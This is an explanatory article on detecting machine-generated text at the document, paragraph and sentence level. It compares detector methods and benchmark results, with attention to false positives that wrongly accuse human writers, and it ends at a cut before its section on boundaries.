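# Detecting machine-generated text by sentence, by paragraph or by document, and the risk of false accusation

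## What a detector measures and the units of text it can judge

A detector of machine-generated text is a program that estimates whether a language model produced a text or a person wrote it without one. It usually bases this estimate on the finished text alone. Teachers use detectors on students' essays, and publishers, employers and online moderators use them on other kinds of writing. A detector can give one verdict on a whole document, or a separate verdict on each paragraph or sentence. The stretch of text that receives one verdict is called the unit of detection.

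Suppose a student submits an essay of ten paragraphs, each with five sentences and 100 tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word that a language model reads and writes one at a time). She wrote nine of the paragraphs and pasted the seventh from a chatbot, which makes the essay a mixed-authorship text. A detector that made no errors would return fifty verdicts at the sentence level and flag the five sentences of paragraph seven. At the paragraph level, it would return ten verdicts and flag one. At the document level, it would return a single verdict, which would be wrong about the nine paragraphs she wrote if it were "machine-generated" and wrong about the pasted paragraph if it were "human."

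### From text to score, and from score to verdict

A detector first turns the text into a number, the score, whatever the unit. Zero-shot detectors compute the score from a language model's word probabilities and need no labelled examples. At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. In an example from *Glimpse* (2024), the text so far is the word "President", and the next token is "Joe" with probability 0.37, "Biden" with 0.24 or "Donald" with 0.11. The oldest kind of zero-shot score, the log-likelihood, is the average logarithm of the probabilities of the tokens that actually appear. "Joe" would contribute −0.99 to the average and "Donald" −2.21. A high average suggests that a machine wrote the text, because machine-generated text uses probable words more consistently than human writing does.

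This score can mislead because some subjects are improbable whoever writes about them. *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild et al., 2024) calls this the capybara problem. If someone asks a chatbot for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist, a detector without access to the request will rate the answer as surprising, and therefore as more likely to be human. Two later methods correct for this by comparing the text with what a model would have been likely to write in the same place.

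The first is Fast-DetectGPT. Bao, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Fast-DetectGPT*, sample thousands of alternative tokens for each position and measure how far the log-probability of the real text, log p(x), lies above the average of the alternatives, μ, in units of their standard deviation, σ:

score = (log p(x) − μ) / σ

Machine-generated passages in their data typically score around 3, and human ones close to 0. The second method, Binoculars, uses two closely related language models. It divides the first model's average surprise at the text (its log-perplexity) by a baseline, the average surprise of one model at the other's predictions. A low ratio suggests machine-generated text, whereas on the other scores a high value does. A GPT-4 passage about a capybara scored 0.73, below the method's threshold of 0.901, so Binoculars correctly classified it as machine-generated even though its raw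 perplexity was high.

Trained detectors make up the other family. Their developers collect texts labelled as human or machine and fit a classifier to them, usually by adjusting the weights of an existing language model until it separates the two classes. Pangram and GPTZero are commercial detectors of this kind. A trained detector can use any regularity in its examples, including ones nobody has identified. Bao, Zhao and colleagues see its dependence on those examples as a weakness, because it may do poorly on subjects or language models missing from them.

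A score becomes a verdict when someone picks a threshold and flags every text that scores above it (or below it, for Binoculars). The usual way to pick one responsibly is to calibrate it on human texts. Rajendhran, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaLens*, set aside about 80,000 documents labelled as human and chose the threshold at which their detector flags 1% of them. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) uses two thresholds, 0.16 and 0.63, to divide the scores of one trained detector, EditLens, into zones for human, edited and AI-generated text. Neither number marks a change in the text itself, so whoever sets a threshold is deciding which mistakes to tolerate.

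### Counting the mistakes

Suppose a detector judges 1,000 units, of which people wrote 900 and a language model generated 100.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 9 | 891 | 900 |
| Machine-generated | 81 | 19 | 100 |
| Total | 90 | 910 | 1,000 |

The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of human-written units that the detector flags. If it flags 9 of 900, the FPR is 1%. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of machine-generated units that it flags. If it flags 81 of 100, the TPR is 81%. Raising the threshold lowers both rates or leaves them unchanged.

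A teacher holding a flagged essay needs a third figure, the false discovery rate, which is the share of flagged units that people wrote. Here it is 9 of 90, or 10%. This rate depends on how common machine-generated text is as well as on the detector. If the same 100 machine texts were mixed with 9,900 human texts instead of 900, the same detector would flag 99 human texts and 81 machine texts. Its FPR would still be 1%, but 55% of the texts it flagged would be human-written.

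All of these rates assume a threshold, but the AUROC does not. It is the chance that a random machine text scores above a random human text, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If three machine texts score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three human texts score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2, the machine text scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, and the AUROC is about 0.89. The measure is convenient for comparing detectors, but it describes the danger to writers poorly. Hans and colleagues call it inadequate on its own because the most worrying harm comes from false positives and AUROC often fails to track the TPR once the FPR falls below 1%. They prefer to report the TPR at an FPR of 0.01%, which is one human text in ten thousand wrongly flagged.

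The rows of the table could count essays, paragraphs or sentences. An FPR of 1% therefore means little until one knows 1% of what.

### The units, defined

Researchers have often left the unit and its labelling rule unstated. Dycke, Sakharova and colleagues (2026), in *'Your AI Text is not Mine'*, supply a vocabulary for both. They begin with a text's genesis, a record of how it came about, which marks every token as human (H), AI, or mixed (MX, for example a person's word that a model corrected). A detection task, which they call a notion, is then a pair N = (B, M). The partition B cuts the document into consecutive spans that cover all of it without overlapping. The labelling rule M assigns each span H or AI. For the commonest tasks, the rule depends on the AI-token ratio of a span x:

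ar(x) = (number of tokens in x marked AI) / (number of tokens in x)

The correct label for the span is AI if ar(x) ≥ τ, and H otherwise, where τ is a number between 0 and 1. This τ defines the correct label and is separate from the detector's threshold, which turns a score into a verdict.

In document-level detection, B leaves the whole text as one span. The student's essay has 100 AI tokens out of 1,000, a ratio of 0.1, so its correct label is H if τ is 0.5 and AI if τ is 0.1. The task assumes that a person or a machine produced the document in one go. This assumption suits the search for networks of propaganda bots but does not hold for the student's essay.

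Sentence-level detection splits the text into sentences and labels each one. Five sentences in the essay have a ratio of 1 and the other forty-five have a ratio of 0, so any τ above 0 gives the same fifty labels. The reader has to decide what those labels imply about the essay as a whole.

Boundary-level detection has no fixed unit of length. It assumes that the text switches between human and AI passages exactly β times, and places the switches to mislabel as few tokens as possible, judged by each token's true origin. With β = 2, the switches fall at the two ends of paragraph seven and every token gets the right label. With β = 1, the best labelling puts the switch next to the document's first or last token and mislabels 101 tokens, including the whole pasted paragraph.

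Dycke and colleagues do not define a paragraph-level task, but their scheme can accommodate one if the document is divided into paragraphs. Bsharat, Liu and colleagues (2026), who introduce OpAI-Bench, a collection of progressively edited texts for testing detectors, write a document as a sequence of paragraphs, D = (p₁, …, pₘ), and each paragraph as a sequence of sentences. Paragraph-level detection uses p₁ to pₘ as its spans and keeps the same labelling rule. In the example, this yields one AI label and nine H labels. If the student had pasted only three of the five sentences in paragraph seven, the ratio would be about 0.6, and at τ = 0.5 the correct label would still be AI, even though she wrote two of the sentences herself. The definition sets no minimum length, so a paragraph counts as one unit whether it fills a line or a page.

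A detector may read more text than the unit it judges. A researcher can submit each sentence of a text separately, but GPTZero and Pangram process the full document. GPTZero then labels individual sentences, though it declines to label some, and Pangram marks spans. When such a tool judges a sentence, its verdict may depend partly on the neighbouring sentences. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) accordingly questions the habit of treating detector outputs as signs of a text's origin regardless of context.

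Labels for small units can also be combined into a score for the whole document. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) uses Pangram to label successive windows of text in each book, and the book's score is the percentage of windows with any label other than "Human Written". A score of up to 25% counts as light AI text and anything higher as substantial. If the windows matched the paragraphs of the student's essay, a detector that labelled them all correctly would give the essay 10%. The score is calculated from individual labels, each of which may be wrong. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* makes the same point about Pangram's percentages, which are outputs of the detector and not independently established proportions of AI text.

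### The correct label for edited text

Pasted text is the easy case because every token has one author and therefore a correct label, whether or not a detector can find it. Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025), in *EditLens*, call such text heterogeneous. If the student instead wrote paragraph seven herself and asked the chatbot to paraphrase it, the ideas are still hers, but every word may be the model's. Thai and colleagues call this homogeneous mixed text and argue that neither "human" nor "machine" is a correct label for any word or sentence of it, which makes sentence-level and boundary-level detection ill-posed.

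Their alternative is to measure how much a text has been edited. During training they compare the edited text with the original, for instance by the cosine distance between numerical representations of the two, and the detector learns to predict that distance from the edited text alone. The method still needs a threshold, so they inspected examples by hand and decided that a text with a distance below 0.03, roughly a corrected typo or an added comma, still counts as entirely human-written.

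Other researchers classify AI-edited text differently, sometimes in opposite ways. Dycke and colleagues count only tokens marked AI towards the ratio. If the record marks the paraphrased words as mixed, the paragraph has a ratio of 0 and counts as human at any τ above 0. Bsharat and colleagues label a sentence and every word in it as AI-edited if a model rewrote the sentence, and they label a document AI if it contains any AI-edited content. If a model changes two words in a twenty-word sentence, they label all twenty words AI-edited and the whole document AI.

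*MixDetect* (Bao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) would count eighteen of those twenty words as unchanged. It aligns the edited text with its source and labels each word as kept, substituted or inserted. A kept word scores 0, an inserted word scores 1, and a substituted word scores higher the more its meaning in context has changed. The total for a text is S = Q × M, where Q is the share of words affected and M is the average intensity of the changes to them. The student's essay with its pasted paragraph has Q = 0.1 and M = 1, so S = 0.1. An essay in which a model lightly altered half the words, with M = 0.2, also has S = 0.1. Few teachers would treat the two essays alike, which is a fair argument against reducing a mixed document to one number. The word labels also miss deletions, because a deleted word is no longer in the text.

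Researchers also disagree about which contribution to a text matters. In *Beyond the Final Actor*, Li, Sheng and colleagues use four classes that record separately who created a text and who edited it. They do so because a person's draft polished by a model and a model's draft disguised as human writing often call for different treatment. Rajendhran and colleagues instead separate the source of the words from the source of the ideas. A story that a person writes from a machine's outline counts as human if judged by its words and as AI if judged by its ideas.

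Geng and Poibeau (2025), in *On the Detectability of LLM-Generated Text*, conclude that the field has no consistent definition of the text it is trying to detect. The definition in one survey they cite includes any text that a machine "produced, modified, or extended". They add that human and machine text differ in how they were produced, but a detector can examine only the finished text. If a student and a chatbot both write "The evidence on this point is mixed", the correct labels for the two sentences differ.

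These choices affect the error rates. If a detector flags an essay whose grammar a model has corrected, the flag is a false positive under one rule and a true positive under another, so a published FPR on edited text is hard to interpret without knowing which rule was used. As long as labels follow the genesis and τ is above 0, a unit containing only text that no model touched is human under every rule, and flagging it is a false accusation.

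A smaller unit is more likely to have a single author, so its correct label depends less on τ, and a flag on it locates the suspect words more precisely. But it also gives the detector less evidence. *SenFlow* (2026) observes that individual sentences offer limited stylistic cues. Smaller units also mean more verdicts on each honest essay. If the FPR were 1% for every size of unit, the student's essay would receive an average of 0.09 false flags when judged by its nine paragraphs and 0.45 when judged by its forty-five sentences. The dispute over units is about how to weigh precision in locating machine text against the added chances of accusing a person wrongly.

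## The case for judging one paragraph at a time

Supporters of judging by paragraph see it as a compromise between locating machine text and having enough words to judge. They argue that writers often add machine text a paragraph at a time, which a verdict on the whole document hides, and that a single sentence provides too little evidence. In the ten-paragraph essay described above, a detector would have 100 tokens for each paragraph verdict and about 20 for each sentence verdict.

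Verma, Fleisig and colleagues (2023), in *Ghostbuster*, come closest to saying outright that the paragraph is the realistic unit. They write that paragraph-level detection is useful when, "as is often the case", AI helped with only portions of an assignment, but they give no figures for how often this happens. Wu, Cheung and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts*, choose paragraphs because individual sentences often lack contextual cues and are easy to confuse with human writing. That reason alone would favour the whole document even more strongly, so the case for the paragraph depends on whether machine text usually makes up only part of a document.

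### How machine text gets into an essay

Logs of people writing are the most direct evidence. In *NIRVANA*, Jelson, Jang and colleagues (2026) asked 77 US college students to write an essay about automation, with a version of ChatGPT available in a separate tab. They recorded every keystroke, chatbot question and paste. The median essay had 344 words, and the median student asked the chatbot two questions. The students ranged from "Lead Authors" to "Vibe Writers", based on how they contributed and revised.

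Because the students asked so few questions, any machine text in a typical essay probably came from one or two answers, which is consistent with pasted blocks. The number of questions doesn't show how large those blocks were. *An Empirical Study to Understand How Students Use ChatGPT for Writing Essays* (2025) classifies the same students' requests, using the paragraph as a dividing line. Asking for up to a paragraph of text on stated content counts as help in putting ideas into words, while asking for more counts as handing over planning and reviewing as well. But these categories describe what students requested, which may differ from what they kept. The logs also list a student who retyped an answer in her own words as the author of those words.

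The second step, that a document verdict hides such passages, is easier to accept. *Span-level Detection of AI-generated Scientific Text via Contrastive Learning and Structural Calibration* (2025) criticises document classifiers for giving a single decision without locating the machine text. In a test in *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts*, Pangram rated a published article 93% human, although the article attributed many passages to ChatGPT. However, some of those passages lay in segments that Pangram had labelled human with high confidence. The error therefore came partly from the local verdicts, and a paragraph-by-paragraph breakdown would still have misled a reader. The result also comes from a single PDF, which included references and editorial matter.

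*Advancing Machine-Generated Text Detection from an Easy to Hard Supervision Perspective* (2025) tests the third step directly. It compares the TPR of the same kinds of detector on sentences and on paragraphs, at an FPR of 1%, and finds sentences significantly harder. It therefore recommends that researchers concentrate on sentences, the reverse of Wu and colleagues' recommendation. The measurement cannot show which recommendation is right, because Wu and colleagues' is about which tool to use now and this paper's is about where research is needed.

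### Two meanings of "realistic"

A unit can be realistic because it matches how machine text enters documents, or because it matches how much text a detector receives in use. The two units can differ. A student may paste one paragraph, but her teacher will usually upload the whole essay. On Wikipedia they are more often the same, because an editor may add a single paragraph and a reviewer then has to judge that addition.

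*On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) uses the second meaning when it calls input of many sentences "very common and practical". In its experiments, a simple detector did very poorly on single words but reached an AUROC above 0.85 on paragraphs or groups of sentences. This shows that more text helps, but a group of sentences need not be a paragraph, and the result would support longer units equally well. Verma and colleagues' argument about partly assisted assignments uses the first meaning.

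### Ghostbuster's proposal

Ghostbuster is a trained detector. It computes each token's probability under several weak language models, searches for useful combinations of those probabilities, and passes the best ones to a simple classifier. On whole documents, typically of 450 to 560 words, it scored 99.0 F1. (F1 combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of machine texts flagged, and 100 is perfect.)

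Verma and colleagues then trimmed the documents to lengths between 10 and 1,000 tokens. Performance dropped substantially at 100 tokens or fewer and levelled off at around 500. They concluded that it was difficult to tell whether a model had generated an individual paragraph. The pasted paragraph in the example essay is 100 tokens long, which puts it just inside the unreliable range.

Ghostbuster left paragraph-level detection to future work but proposed a benchmark for it, along with benchmarks for two easier tasks. The easiest is to decide whether a known author wrote a document, given that author's earlier work. The next is to judge a full document without that earlier work, and the hardest is to find which paragraphs of a document a model generated. The paper's own modelling covered only whole documents. In 2023, paragraph-level detection was arguably the problem teachers actually faced,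 but Ghostbuster's results gave little reason to think a detector could solve it.

### TSM-Bench and realistic Wikipedia editing

Quaremba, Black and colleagues (2026), in *TSM-BENCH*, took up the question of realism on a larger scale. Earlier benchmarks mostly used generic prompts such as "Write an article about machine learning." Wikipedia editors tend to give models narrower jobs and supply some of the material, which brings the output closer to what a person would have written. Drawing on two studies of editors, Quaremba and colleagues built their benchmark from these tasks:

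- **Introductory paragraph.** The model writes the opening paragraph of a new section, guided by questions about its content and by retrieved web pages.
- **Paragraph continuation.** The model finishes a paragraph that a person began, so the result has two authors.
- **Summarisation.** The model writes an article's lead section from the body of the article.
- **Text style transfer.** The model rewrites a biased sentence or paragraph to meet Wikipedia's neutrality policy, changing as little as possible.

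Six language models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek, produced 152,910 texts in English, Portuguese and Vietnamese. Quaremba and colleagues paired these with 25,485 human texts. The human texts all predate the release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so hardly any are likely to contain undisclosed machine writing.

They tested twelve detectors. Four of them, used as their developers supplied them, were between 92% and 98% accurate on English articles that GPT-4o wrote from a generic prompt. Accuracy is the share of correct verdicts, and guessing would score 50% because the tests used equal numbers of human and machine texts. On the editing tasks, the same four scored between 47% and 73%. Binoculars fell from 97% to 56% on introductory paragraphs and to 47% on continuations.

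Length may explain some of this fall. The generic prompt asked for a whole article, while the editing tasks called for a paragraph, a lead section or a sentence, and Quaremba and colleagues leave the effect of length to future work. But a second experiment suggests that length is not the main cause. They trained mDeBERTa, a multilingual language model, as a detector on generic Wikipedia articles. Its accuracy was 100% on other generic articles but 50.2%, about chance, on the English task texts. When they trained it on the task texts instead, it scored 90.7% on those and 92.8% on the generic articles. The detector trained on generic text had relied heavily on formatting marks such as "==" and "#", which don't help to classify an ordinary paragraph.

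### The same task on sentences and on paragraphs

Neutral rewriting is the useful task for comparing units, because Quaremba and colleagues ran it in English on both single sentences and paragraphs. The results, averaged over the six language models, were as follows:

| Detector | Accuracy on sentences | Accuracy on paragraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Two trained detectors, average | 64.0% | 79.7% |
| GECScore (assumes people make more grammatical errors) | 64.2% | 73.8% |
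| Fast-DetectGPT, single-model version | 52.5% | 59.3% |
| Binoculars | 51.9% | 57.1% |
| BiScope (compares a model's predictions with the tokens present) | 57.3% | 57.3% |

Nearly every detector did better on paragraphs. The trained detectors improved the most, by 15.7 percentage points. BiScope did not improve, and the other zero-shot methods in the table, except GECScore, stayed close to chance even with a full paragraph.

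The earlier version of the benchmark, *WETBench* (Quaremba, Black and colleagues, 2025), gave similar results. It used four of the same language models, and the trained detectors averaged 61% accuracy on sentences and 77% on paragraphs. The two benchmarks share their source texts, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent benchmarks would be.

The size of the gap may depend on how the paragraphs were chosen. For *WETBench*, Quaremba and colleagues collected paragraphs in which Wikipedia editors had corrected bias in at least three adjacent sentences. A model neutralising such a paragraph can make changes in several places, and the traces it leaves can add up. The collection excluded paragraphs in which only one sentence needed correcting. For those, judging the whole paragraph might have a much smaller advantage over judging that sentence alone, or none.

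As with other edited text, the "machine" label is debatable here, because the model was instructed to change as little as possible. *HACo-Det* (2025) argues that words left unchanged by a machine paraphrase should still be credited to their original author. On that view, a detector that correctly flags one of these paragraphs also attributes a person's words to a machine.

Accuracy also combines false accusations and missed machine text into one figure. If the trained detectors made both errors equally often, they flagged about one human paragraph in five and more than one human sentence in three. The rate is clearly lower for paragraphs, but both rates are too high for a teacher to act on a flag. For the zero-shot methods, Quaremba and colleagues chose the threshold that maximised the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, which in effect treats accusing an honest writer as no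 worse than missing a machine text.

### When the author changes inside a paragraph

The most serious objection is that writers may switch between their own text and a model's within a paragraph. Dycke and colleagues recorded people writing with language models in an editor that could continue a text or revise a selected passage. The texts averaged 459 words and switched between human and machine tokens about 23 times. If evenly spaced, the switches would come about every 19 words, roughly the length of a sentence. *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?* (2026) analyses writing logs in which AI insertions averaged about 68 characters, or roughly a dozen words, and the writers' own bursts of typing averaged about 36 characters.

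The software probably accounts for much of this. Writers in the second set of logs accepted suggestions as they worked, which encourages small insertions, while copying from a chat window makes larger blocks more likely. So the claim that machine text comes in whole paragraphs may be right for a student who copies from a chatbot but wrong for one whose word processor suggests how to finish a sentence. As writing assistants move into the editor, the argument from realism could get weaker.

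Mixing also reduces the evidence in a paragraph. Wu and colleagues derive a bound for the best possible detector. In its simplest case, the number of sentences needed grows with 1/(1 − α)², where α is the share of a machine text that reads like human writing. If half the sentences read that way, the detector needs four times as many as it would if none did. Some dilution occurs even without a human co-author, because models also write stock sentences such as "Thank you for your letter."

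One reply is that a detector can learn to recognise mixed paragraphs. The continuation task in TSM-Bench tests this. Trained detectors were 85.3% accurate on the English continuations, only slightly below the 86.8% they reached on introductory paragraphs written entirely by a model. The zero-shot methods did much worse, mostly near chance.

However, when Quaremba and colleagues trained mDeBERTa only on English continuations by GPT-4o, it scored 92.0% on that task and about 50% on each of the others. The training helped only with continuations, and a teacher does not know in advance which kind of machine help to look for. Even when the detector correctly flags a continuation, the flag also covers the opening that a person wrote.

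Another reply is to keep the paragraph as context but judge smaller stretches of text. *Span-level Detection of AI-generated Scientific Text via Contrastive Learning and Structural Calibration* proposes marking such stretches within a document while using its section and paragraph structure. It attributes unstable boundaries in earlier systems partly to their ignoring that structure. Alternatively, a detector could grade the paragraph, much as EditLens grades the extent of editing. *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026) replaces the yes-or-no verdict with levels of AI involvement, including "low", "high" and "fully AI-generated". Grading seems more accurate for a paragraph that a student and a model revised together.

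In *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts*, identical sentences changed category after the text around them changed, though the trials were too few and too loosely controlled to show why. If neighbouring text can change a verdict, a paragraph a student wrote herself might be labelled differently depending on what she pasted beside it, and her own writing should not be put at risk that way.

Judging sentences instead of paragraphs also risks more false accusations. When Dycke and colleagues moved from documents to sentences, Pangram's false positive rate rose from 15.5% to 33.5% and GPTZero's from 11.5% to 18.1%. These figures overstate the danger to people who use no AI, because a document or sentence counted as human if less than half its tokens came from a model. Dycke and colleagues did not test paragraphs, so any estimate of where paragraphs would fall between those rates is a guess.

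### Short paragraphs and hard ones

Because paragraphs vary in length, a single error rate for them averages over very different tasks. The Wikipedia benchmarks partly avoid this problem. For their paragraph collection, Quaremba and colleagues kept only paragraphs with at least three sentences and a reference, and excluded any whose word count was more than two standard deviations from the average. They then balanced the sample across short, medium and long paragraphs. These choices are sensible for an experiment, but a teacher checking a student's essay cannot leave out its two-sentence paragraphs.

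The usual way to handle short paragraphs is to set a minimum length and either withhold a verdict on paragraphs below it or merge them with their neighbours. Withholding is safer for the writer but leaves parts of the document unjudged. Merging gives the detector more words but may join a human paragraph to a machine one, which loses the main advantage of judging by paragraph. Either way, the detector no longer judges paragraphs as writers divide them. A minimum near 100 tokens, the length at which Verma and colleagues found Ghostbuster unreliable, would exclude many paragraphs in ordinary essays.

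The remaining objection is that realistic machine-written paragraphs are hard to detect, since detectors that score above 90% on generic articles do worse on them. Supporters can answer that generic articles are easier to detect but few users need to check them, and that training on realistic text recovers much of the loss. The trained detectors in TSM-Bench averaged between 85% and 91% on English paragraphs and lead sections written for specific tasks. TSM-Bench's twelve detectors did not include Pangram or GPTZero, which had much lower false positive rates than most of the open detectors in Dycke and colleagues' tests.

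That answer justifies research on single paragraphs better than it justifies accusing anyone on the basis of one. The trained detectors had learned from examples of the same task by the same language model, an advantage that a detector in a classroom would often lack. That the tasks are realistic is also partly an assumption. In *WETBench*, Quaremba and colleagues acknowledged that they had no empirical evidence that editors systematically use models in the ways they designed. The later paper cites a further survey of editors but still does not guarantee that they do.

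## The case for labelling every sentence

If the student in the example essay wrote four sentences of paragraph seven and copied only the fifth from a chatbot, labelling the whole paragraph machine-generated wrongly accuses her over four sentences of her own, while labelling it human misses the one she copied. Only labelling smaller units can classify every sentence correctly. Dycke and colleagues' recordings showed that such small insertions are common in at least some settings.

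Zhang, Qin and Plummer (2024), in *Machine-generated Text Localization*, argue that even paragraph-level detection may be too coarse to catch a change to a single sentence. Their main concern is misinformation. In one of their examples, a language model's text replaces parts of a news article about trials of Alzheimer's drugs, so that a doctor appears to doubt that the drugs would work for most people. A detector that labelled the whole article human-written would be right about most of the words but would miss the ones that changed its message.

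A marked sentence also gives the reader something to check. An editor can look up the claim, and a teacher can ask the student what it means or search for it in an earlier draft. Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting LLM-Generated Tokens in Human–LLM Coauthored Text*, write that locating machine text can narrow the search for invented facts. But these checks rarely settle who wrote a sentence, because a false claim may be the student's own mistake and a sentence she cannot explain may come from a book.

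### Why sentence labels can both lower and raise false positives

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) argued in *SeqXGPT* that document detectors struggle with mixed or very short texts, which can raise both false positives and misses. They said sentence labels could also "significantly reduce the risk of misidentification". The usual worry, however, is that making more judgements produces more false flags. Turnitin, whose detector many universities use, has put its own false positive rate for sentences at about 4%.

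Both claims can be true because they refer to different quantities. Suppose a class hands in 100 essays of 50 sentences each. Ninety are entirely the students' own, and each of the other ten contains one pasted paragraph of five sentences. A document detector flags all ten mixed essays and 1% of the honest ones. A sentence detector flags 3% of human-written sentences, and its errors are independent.

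| | Document detector | Sentence detector |
|---|---|---|
| Human sentences under a "machine" verdict | 495 | about 149 |
| Honest essays with at least one flag | about 1 | about 70 |

Of the 495 sentences, 450 are ones that students wrote themselves in the ten mixed essays. Sentence labels clear most of those, which is the gain Wang and colleagues had in mind. But they also flag at least one sentence in most of the essays that students wrote entirely themselves. If no student had pasted anything, the document detector would wrongly flag fewer sentences and fewer essays.

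The case for labelling every sentence depends partly on how common mixed essays are and partly on what a flag leads to. If the teacher opens a case over any marked sentence, about 70 honest students will face one. If she ignores essays with fewer than five marked sentences, the number drops to one or two, but she is then judging whole essays again, with the sentence labels as her evidence. The number would drop less if errors clustered in neighbouring sentences, as they can when a detector reads those sentences together.

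Wang and colleagues did not test their claim by giving both kinds of verdict on the same mixed documents. Their experiments are more informative about how much of the document a detector should read before it labels a sentence.

### A sentence alone, or a sentence among its neighbours

A detector can read the whole document before it labels individual sentences, as GPTZero does. In Wang and colleagues' version, which they call sequence labelling, the detector labels every word and then gives each sentence the label that most of its words received. In sentence classification, the detector sees only one sentence at a time.

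SeqXGPT is a sequence labeller. It computes the log-probability of each word under four language models that were already public in 2023, including GPT-2 and LLaMA, and treats the four series rather like sound waves. A convolutional network finds local patterns in these series, and a second network relates those patterns across the document. For training and testing, Wang and colleagues took 6,000 human documents and built 6,000 mixed ones for each of five language models. Each mixed document opened with one to three human sentences, and the model wrote the rest.

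In the test that combined all five models, SeqXGPT mislabelled 5.5% of human sentences. Wang and colleagues also trained two detectors from RoBERTa, a language model that researchers often adapt for classification. The one that classified each sentence alone mislabelled 8.2% of human sentences and the one that labelled whole sequences mislabelled 11.1%, so using neighbouring sentences as context evidently does not protect human writers by itself.

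The difference was much larger on wholly human documents, where the detectors combined their labels into one verdict. The RoBERTa sequence labeller attributed 63.5% of these documents to a machine, compared with 8.0% for the RoBERTa detector that was given sentences alone and 6.5% for SeqXGPT. Wang and colleagues attributed this weakness to the training data, in which human writing came only from the first three sentences of a document. A detector that is given the whole document could learn from such data that human text comes first and soon stops. That would improve its benchmark results but make it more likely to flag an essay written entirely by a person.

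Context did help in a harder test, where detectors had to name the model behind each sentence in unfamiliar kinds of text. The RoBERTa sequence labeller reached a macro-F1 of 60.6 there, against 35.2 for its single-sentence counterpart. (Macro-F1 averages the F1 of each class, so a detector cannot score well by getting only the commonest class right.)

SeqXGPT itself is now mainly of historical interest. Bsharat and colleagues ran it, without retraining it, on text that recent models had edited, and it found almost none of the edited sentences.

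### How SenFlow labels a document

*SenFlow*, from June 2026, takes the idea of using neighbours much further. It uses a new benchmark, MOSAIC, which has 16,000 mixed documents based on biomedical abstracts and BBC news articles. To make each one, the researchers blanked out about 30% of the sentences, in one to three separate blocks, and asked DeepSeek-V3.2 or Kimi K2 to fill the gaps with sentences that fitted the context. They discarded results whose generated sentences were far longer or shorter than the human ones. They also discarded documents whose overall perplexity changed too much after the insertions, which removes the easiest cue for a zero-shot detector.

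The detector works in four steps:

1. A version of the language model Llama 3.1, tuned to imitate the two generators, reads the whole document once. It supplies a numerical summary of each sentence's meaning and the probability of each of its tokens.
2. Smaller networks combine these into one representation per sentence.
3. The sentences become points in a graph. Each is linked to the sentences one and two places away, and to as many as three others that resemble it most. Information passes along the links, so a sentence's representation comes to reflect its neighbours. After training, position carried 83% of the weight and resemblance 17%.
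4. A final component, a conditional random field, picks the best sequence of labels for the whole document. It had learned to favour keeping the same label over switching by a factor of about 2.5.

On MOSAIC, SenFlow reached an average macro-F1 of 0.940, while Fast-DetectGPT scored 0.581 and Binoculars 0.667 on the same task. Labelling every sentence as human would score about 0.41, so the two zero-shot detectors did only modestly better than that.

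The comparison is a little unfair to them. They received one sentence at a time and a single threshold, whereas SenFlow had trained on thousands of documents from the same two generators. Other trained detectors came closer, and all of them did worse on a generator or subject that was missing from their training:

| Trained detector | Familiar material | New generator | New subject |
|---|---|---|---|
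| SeqXGPT, retrained | 0.806 | 0.736 | 0.762 |
| SenDetEX, the previous best | 0.924 | 0.854 | 0.769 |
| SenFlow | 0.940 | 0.868 | 0.811 |

Removing the graph lowered SenFlow's score from 0.940 to 0.922, and removing the conditional random field lowered it to 0.931. These modest losses probably understate how much the surrounding sentences contribute, because even the reduced versions relied on a language model that had read the whole document.

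Some of the score may also reflect a difference in sentence length. In the biomedical documents, DeepSeek's sentences averaged 13 words and the human ones 27. All four trained methods in the comparison found DeepSeek's insertions easier to detect than Kimi's, whose sentences were closer to human length. The paper treats this as a correlation, not as proof that the detectors were using length. If the detectors do use length, they might do worse on a chatbot that writes sentences as long as the student's.

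SenFlow's results include no false positive rate for wholly human documents, because every document in MOSAIC contains machine text. The nearest figure is an error rate of 2.85% on human sentences in the middle of human passages. At that rate, the detector would wrongly mark one or two sentences in a 50-sentence essay written entirely by a person. The rate might not carry over to such essays, because the detector was trained only on documents that are 30% machine-written.

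SenFlow's preference for unbroken runs can also make it flag human sentences that follow machine-written ones. In one of the paper's examples, a ten-sentence news report about a terrorism suspect, Kimi wrote sentences two, three and ten. SenFlow marked three to six and ten, so it missed one machine sentence and flagged three human ones. The reporter would have been wrongly accused of using a machine for those three, which is the kind of error sentence labels are meant to prevent. The same preference helped on another report, where SenFlow labelled all ten sentences correctly and SenDetEX flagged two human ones.

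### Pooling neighbouring sentences

SenFlow learns how to combine evidence from neighbouring sentences, but the effect of combining is easier to see in simpler methods. Zhang and colleagues inserted passages from five language models into *New York Times* articles and compared three ways of finding them. In the simplest, a RoBERTa detector judged each sentence alone. In the second, it judged three consecutive sentences at a time and gave all three the same label. The window moved along one sentence at a time, so most sentences received several labels, and a majority vote decided the final one. In the third, a small added network called AdaLoc also read three sentences at once but gave each its own label before the vote.

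Average precision, which summarises how reliable the flags are across all thresholds, rose from 50.7 for single sentences to 65.0 with voting and 78.5 with AdaLoc. Random guessing scored 22.6. The gain from voting is better evidence for pooling than the gain from AdaLoc, because voting used the same underlying detector as the single-sentence test, while AdaLoc also had extra training on articles of this kind.

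Zhang and colleagues also compared AdaLoc with GPTZero on 30 student essays with ChatGPT passages mixed in. AdaLoc detected 40% of the machine-written sentences and GPTZero 19%. GPTZero often classified the whole essay as human-written and then gave every sentence the same label. The test was small and is now old, but it illustrates how the surrounding text can cause a detector to miss a pasted sentence as well as help it find one.

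### Looking for the boundaries

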